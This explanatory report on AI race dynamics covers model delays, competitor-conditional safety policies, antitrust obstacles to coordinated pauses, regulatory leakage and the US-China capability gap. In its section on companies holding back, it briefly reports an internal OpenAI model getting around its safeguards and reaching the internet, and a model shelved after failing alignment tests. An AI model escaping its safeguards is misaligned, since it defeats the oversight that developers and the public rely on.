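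This matters for developers' warnings because a company that describes a dangerous new ability also reveals its progress to competitors. But a 2023 model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualifies the result. In their model, better performance raises a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They find that information has opposing effects, because teams race harder when they discover they are close but can relax when they discover they are far apart. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

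Leaders who present AI as a contest with one winner may also make cooperation harder, according to *AI race*, a wiki entry. Armstrong and colleagues assume such a contest. In the actual market, several developers have sold competing models for years, so a company that falls behind for a few months can usually recover.

### What happened when companies held back

Developers have delayed or limited models several times. The table lists four cases.

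| Case | What the company withheld | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions of a model that wrote text | Nine months for the largest |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Access for the general public | About two months until a similar public model |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The whole model | OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
| Anthropic's next generation of models, 2026 | The start of training | At least six weeks |

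OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, so it released only a small version in February 2019 and held back the full model until November. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had built and released a copy about the same size as the full model, using roughly $50,000 of computing. OpenAI lost little, because GPT-2 was a research project, not a product. By November, OpenAI had reported no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay may have prevented little harm.

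Mythos was a much more valuable model. It had a limited release in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its hacking abilities within a month. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the same class, in June. The delay gave software makers a head start of weeks, but OpenAI had a comparable model for about half of that time.

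Anthropic does not seem to have suffered lasting commercial damage. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It might have earned more by selling Mythos to everyone in April, but the limited release was good publicity, and the new customers it attracted may have offset some of any lost revenue.

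OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. Reuters reported in September that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Giving up a finished product was a bigger sacrifice than making a promise would have been. But GPT-6.2 Astra followed too soon to show whether customers would leave a company that was slow to release.

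OpenAI had also paused training in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. A company whose model has just done this has an obvious reason to stop training, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic's delay in November followed no such incident. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and said it might wait longer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, waiting six weeks would cut its lead by nearly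 half. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse.

Anthropic also moved staff away from improving its models. It had already shifted dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. They stayed at the company, so no competitor gained them. Jacob Coxon's departure, the only one that became famous that autumn, was a protest against racing ahead, which suggests that a developer can lose staff by moving too fast.

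Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on future models for 14 days after training it. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The theory of races predicts such a difference, because a company loses less by waiting if its competitors must wait too.

It is too early to know whether anyone gained from Anthropic's delay. The day before Amodei announced it, Google DeepMind said Gemini had progressed recently because AI was helping to improve its own successors, so at least one competitor was still moving quickly. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November.

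These cases probably understate how much a company loses by holding back, because companies choose when to do so and are more likely to when they have a comfortable lead or a model with obvious faults. The cases show that a leading developer can wait for weeks or a few months without losing its position, but not what would happen if it waited for a year.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers' safety policies allow for competitors being less careful. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its policy saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did lower them, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation.

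Other companies took similar positions in 2025. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and still protect its models better than the competitor did.

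Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Time reported that Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The condition about leading is consistent with models of the AI race, in which a company with a large lead can take more safety precautions.

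In June, Anthropic made the reverse offer, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic argued that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what to do next.

There is a case for letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor falls short. If a less careful company has already released a dangerous model, a more careful one may lose customers by withholding its own without making anyone much safer. The threat to relax safeguards might also discourage competitors from cutting corners. But each company judges for itself whether a competitor has fallen short, and it benefits commercially from deciding that one has. If several companies' policies contain such a clause, one careless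 developer could give all the others an excuse to relax their safeguards.

Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards under competitive pressure also weaken laws, such as California's, that hold companies to their own frameworks, because the company could relax those safeguards without violating its framework. The FRONTIER Act's federal minimums would limit how far it could relax them.

### Does a careful leader set the standard?

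Amodei thinks a careful company can push its rivals to be more careful. In this "race to the top", as he calls it, a developer publishes its safety methods and attracts talented people who care about them, which pushes competitors to match it. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

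Some of the history fits this account. Anthropic published its first policy linking safeguards to dangerous abilities in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and by the end of the month the White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. But Britain's government had asked developers for safety policies before its 2023 summit, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason the others wrote theirs.

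Competitors can copy exceptions as easily as safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published exceptions based on other developers' conduct within six months of Anthropic's. The timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, since each company faced the same pressure, but it is as strong as the evidence that they copied Anthropic's safeguards.

Amodei says a company has more influence over others if it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from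 second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker.

Companies seem most likely to follow a rival's example when the measure is inexpensive or helps with recruiting, such as publishing a policy. They have been less likely to copy delays. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead notes that no developer paused. The closest thing to imitation came on November 30, 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay within hours of Amodei's. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz reports no matching delay.

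### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

A private agreement could in principle solve the problem in the two-company game, but it would look very much like a cartel. In the table, agreeing to test for longer raises each company's earnings from $4 billion to $10 billion. Companies that agreed to delay better products just to protect their profits would also earn more, at their customers' expense.

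Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some agreements, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. A coordinated pause might fall into this category because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell something.

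Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself to pause after a model fails a safety test, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract to pause together is much riskier. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still stop another company's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

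A safety defense may not succeed in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but finding out would take years of litigation, and a company that lost could owe three times the damages.

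On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not call the safety concerns fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as an offer and an acceptance.

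The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors that lobby the government together, even for a rule that would reduce competition. So a developer that wants everyone to slow down has both a legal and a commercial reason to ask for a law.

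Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of the request for a waiver. He said that when companies want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off", and he thought they were seeking barriers to protect themselves from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A month earlier, he had said that competition between model developers looked healthy, citing their almost weekly releases (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). Hanley and Rao (2026) were also critical, calling the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in Washington Monthly.

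Most antitrust experts also oppose an antitrust exemption, though many want clearer guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggest that the Justice Department review specific plans in advance and tell companies whether it would object.

Guidance would help with more modest cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale, possibly because of antitrust concerns. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing test results does not limit what anyone sells, so Ferguson's objection applies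 to it much less than to a deal on speed.

A statute would largely remove the legal problem, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. It would also let elected officials, instead of the leading companies, decide how long a delay lasts and who must observe it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States might begin with domestic regulation before it reaches an international agreement. Developers in other countries could continue at full speed until then.

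## Do strict rules in one country move AI development to another?

Opponents of national AI rules often warn that development will go elsewhere. Economists call this leakage, meaning that a restricted activity moves to companies or countries the restriction doesn't cover. The warning usually combines predictions that companies will relocate, investors will spend less, companies will keep products out of the regulated market, and foreign rivals will catch up. A rule can cause one of these effects without the others. For example, a company can delay a launch in Paris while it keeps building the product in California.

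### Do companies leave?

OpenAI warned about SB 1047 and the AI Act but stayed in both California and Europe. There is no clear sign that any frontier developer has left California because of SB 53. When Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, he blamed a law about transgender students, and a month later he supported SB 1047.

A developer would gain little by moving its offices, because the EU's AI Act covers any developer that sells a model in the EU, and New York's RAISE Act covers models that operate in the state, wherever the developer is based. A company can escape such laws only by giving up its customers in those places. A limit on training is easier to escape, because a company could train a model abroad and then sell it at home, unless the law also covered imported models.

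The clearest case of AI work moving to avoid a rule involves Chinese companies. American export controls forbid selling the best AI chips to China but do not cover renting them remotely. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on such chips in Southeast Asia. An American developer would find it harder to move its training abroad, because 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

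### Does investment fall?

The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. After the law took effect, European startups made fewer deals and raised less money in each, relative to American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones.

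These are large costs, but the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including tiny ones. Laws on frontier developers put most of their duties on a few very large companies, so they should discourage much less investment. A year after California adopted SB 53, Anthropic raised a record $81 billion, so the law evidently did not deter its investors. For comparison, a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

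### Do companies withhold products?

Companies have delayed AI products in Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months later than in the United States and Britain. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 after Irish regulators objected to its plan to train on users' posts, and launched it in the EU in March 2025. European iPhone owners waited about five months longer than Americans for Apple's main AI features, a delay Apple blamed on an EU competition law.

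All three disputes are weak evidence about safety rules, because they were about privacy or competition and began before the AI Act's duties for model makers took effect. They made Europeans wait for the products but did not move any research out of Europe, since the companies had built the products mainly in the United States.

Withholding a product can help a foreign rival if customers switch. In August 2026, five US senators raised this concern about the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models.

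### How far behind are Chinese models?

In Washington, the most influential of the four predictions is that China will catch up. How soon it could do so depends partly on the present gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains the two ways people measure this gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, which has to be forecast.

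The table gives backward-looking estimates from the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, the research group Epoch AI, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's estimate for a model by the Chinese company Z.ai comes from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Models | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
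| DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 on cyber tasks | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, released July 2026 | 4 to 5 months | scaling01 |

Recent news reports give similar figures. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) put the usual Western estimate of the U.S. lead over China at around six months. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lead might grow to nine months.

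The gap also depends on the task. On a popular index of everyday usefulness, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind. But British and American government testers found it much weaker at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

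Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%. If both models already answer most questions correctly, a gap of a few percentage points may represent months of work.

Most of these comparisons use public models, but American developers have kept some of their strongest models private. If a rule delayed the release of such models, Chinese models would seem to catch up even if American research had not slowed.

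The gap in computing power is wider. China has received about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022, a seventh of America's share. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia. About a third of China's total may come from smuggled chips, though that estimate is very uncertain.

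### How much of the lead would safety rules cost?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety rules would add to the cost of training an AI model. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that similar tests would cost a large company $25 million. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. Outside audits and a system for tracking chips might add another 1%.

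Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If rules make training 2% more expensive, the same budget buys about 98% as much training, and the American lead falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

He also treated a tenfold lead in computing power as equal to a lead of one to two years. Assuming every tenfold increase takes the same time, a drop from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens the lead by three to six days. Even if the rules added 10% to the cost, the lead would still be about 9.1 times, which is two to four weeks shorter.

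The estimate is reasonable for the laws Alexander had in mind, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But it covers the cost of paperwork, tests and audits, not the delay from a waiting period, which a company cannot pay to avoid. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the 60 to 90 day waiting period Amodei proposed would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every improvement from January 2027.

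The table compares several rules with a six-month lead, assuming Chinese developers do not slow down. The first row uses Alexander's figures, and the next two use Lifland's.

| Rule | Delay to American AI | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits that add 2% to costs | 3 to 6 days | 2–3% |
| 14-day wait | 2 to 4 weeks | 8–15% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | 33–83% |
| One-year pause in all AI research | 12 months | 200% |

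Contrary to the usual claim, the safety laws that states have passed would not give China the lead, but a long waiting period or a pause by one country could. Small differences in design also matter. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train its next models will hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because its research continues in the meantime.

Alexander accepts that much stronger rules could threaten the American lead, but he thinks chip sales are a far greater threat. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage in computing power to about two times. He calculates that a fall from 10 times to 2 would shorten the lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates that exporting three million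 of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

He adds that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Better security would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model, and chips would be harder to smuggle if they were tracked.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Chinese developers might slow down if American ones did, because they may rely partly on distillation, a cheap way to improve a model by training it on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the practice as a campaign to extract American capabilities despite a growing shortage of computing power.

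*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, releasing those models more slowly might slow AI development everywhere without a treaty. American companies could keep their lead by continuing research in private. The essay describes this as speculation because nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

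The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does well on many tasks but poorly on cyberattacks. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, which could leave less to copy. But Chinese developers have invented methods that American laboratories now use. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that Americans are treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft.

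Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which can undermine an American rule largely regardless of which country leads in AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If the US government blocks a model that is good at hacking, criminals may be able to download a similar one from abroad a few months later. In tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting simulated attacks, and it completed the whole attack on the company network in one of ten attempts. A national rule on releases may therefore give people time to repair their software, but it cannot permanently stop an ability from spreading.

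### How does China regulate AI?

China regulates AI, though Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" can give the opposite impression. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This is closer to a license than anything American developers face. But the rules concentrate on political content and do not cover research that a company keeps to itself, so they would do little to slow the development of a dangerous model.

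Chinese companies also disclose less about catastrophic risks. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025.

China's government may not be in the race that American officials describe. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the country's main AI plan does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The plan aims to spread AI through the economy, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power for one large project. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. If this account is right, Chinese officials may care less about a lead of a few months than Americans do.

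### Who uses the China argument?

Companies have used fear of China to oppose particular bills. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. The publication Transformer, whose main funder has close links with Anthropic, describes both campaigns.

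Developers that warn of danger also use this argument. Altman signed the statement on extinction in 2023. Two years later, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on President Trump's AI plan, and used the race with China to argue for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules. Altman had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch for government money.

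Anthropic mostly uses the argument to ask for tighter limits on China. Its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap (Chhabra 2025). Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so its position fits its business interests as well as its stated fears. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's views on China to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

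David Sacks cites the AI race with China as a reason to oppose safety rules, but he has also questioned limits on selling chips to China. He argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Alexander finds these two positions hard to defend together, since chip sales would shrink America's lead much more than any safety law legislators were considering.

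### Deregulate, keep a lead or negotiate?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that no country gains by abandoning safety rules to win the race. He says deregulation makes three false promises:

- **A lasting lead.** The difference in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules reduce uncertainty, and environmental standards pushed the car industry toward electric vehicles.
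- **Greater security.** Without safeguards, hostile groups get better tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and countries race to release systems they cannot control.

Each country's attempt to win therefore leaves every country less safe.

If rivals catch up within months, as Abiri argues, a country gains little by deregulating, but its safeguards also keep a dangerous ability scarce for only months. His claim that investment flows toward regulated markets does not fit the GDPR studies. His security argument is the strongest, because an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would harm people in the leading country too.

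Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should keep a lead in AI, which it thinks could be 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the loopholes in export controls. It argues that in a close race, companies would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also called a tight race the greatest danger.

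Race models support part of this argument, since a company with a large lead can be more cautious without falling behind. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to do safety work. A government that rejected every delay to protect its lead would get no safety benefit from that lead.

Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development. He thinks the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, and doubts that it realistically could be, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show it was serious, and then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

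Amodei opposes a pause but wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. After President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House took steps toward a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents, and Amodei praised those steps in November. A hotline is far short of a limit on development, and Volz and Metz had reported low expectations for any serious accord.

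An international AI agreement would need a way to catch cheating and a reason for countries to join. The Montreal Protocol limited members' trade with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. Access to chips could do the same for an AI treaty, and devices that report a chip's location would help inspectors find secret training. But mistrust makes such a treaty less likely. Transformer quotes an American researcher who heard a Chinese conference participant complain about the opening line of Trump's AI plan, which declares a race for "global dominance". The participant said the line had made life harder for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

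### When rules spread instead

Strict rules in a large market can also spread to other places. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU writes its laws. It happens when a market is too valuable for a company to abandon and following the strictest rule everywhere is cheaper than making a separate version of its product. Microsoft, for example, extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide in 2018. Other governments may also copy the law itself, as Brazil did with much of the GDPR.

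Some AI rules should spread easily to other countries. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so it cannot test the model or protect it from theft only for Europeans. Illinois's audits may reach the whole United States for the same reason. Rules on launch dates, privacy settings or single features are less likely to spread, because companies can much more easily vary these by country, as the European delays show.

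Governments can also press other countries to loosen their rules, as Abiri notes the Trump administration has done with American allies. The Brussels effect also depends on a company having something to lose in the regulated market. A Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, or gives its models away, has little reason to follow European rules, and no Chinese company was among the first to sign the EU's Code of Practice.
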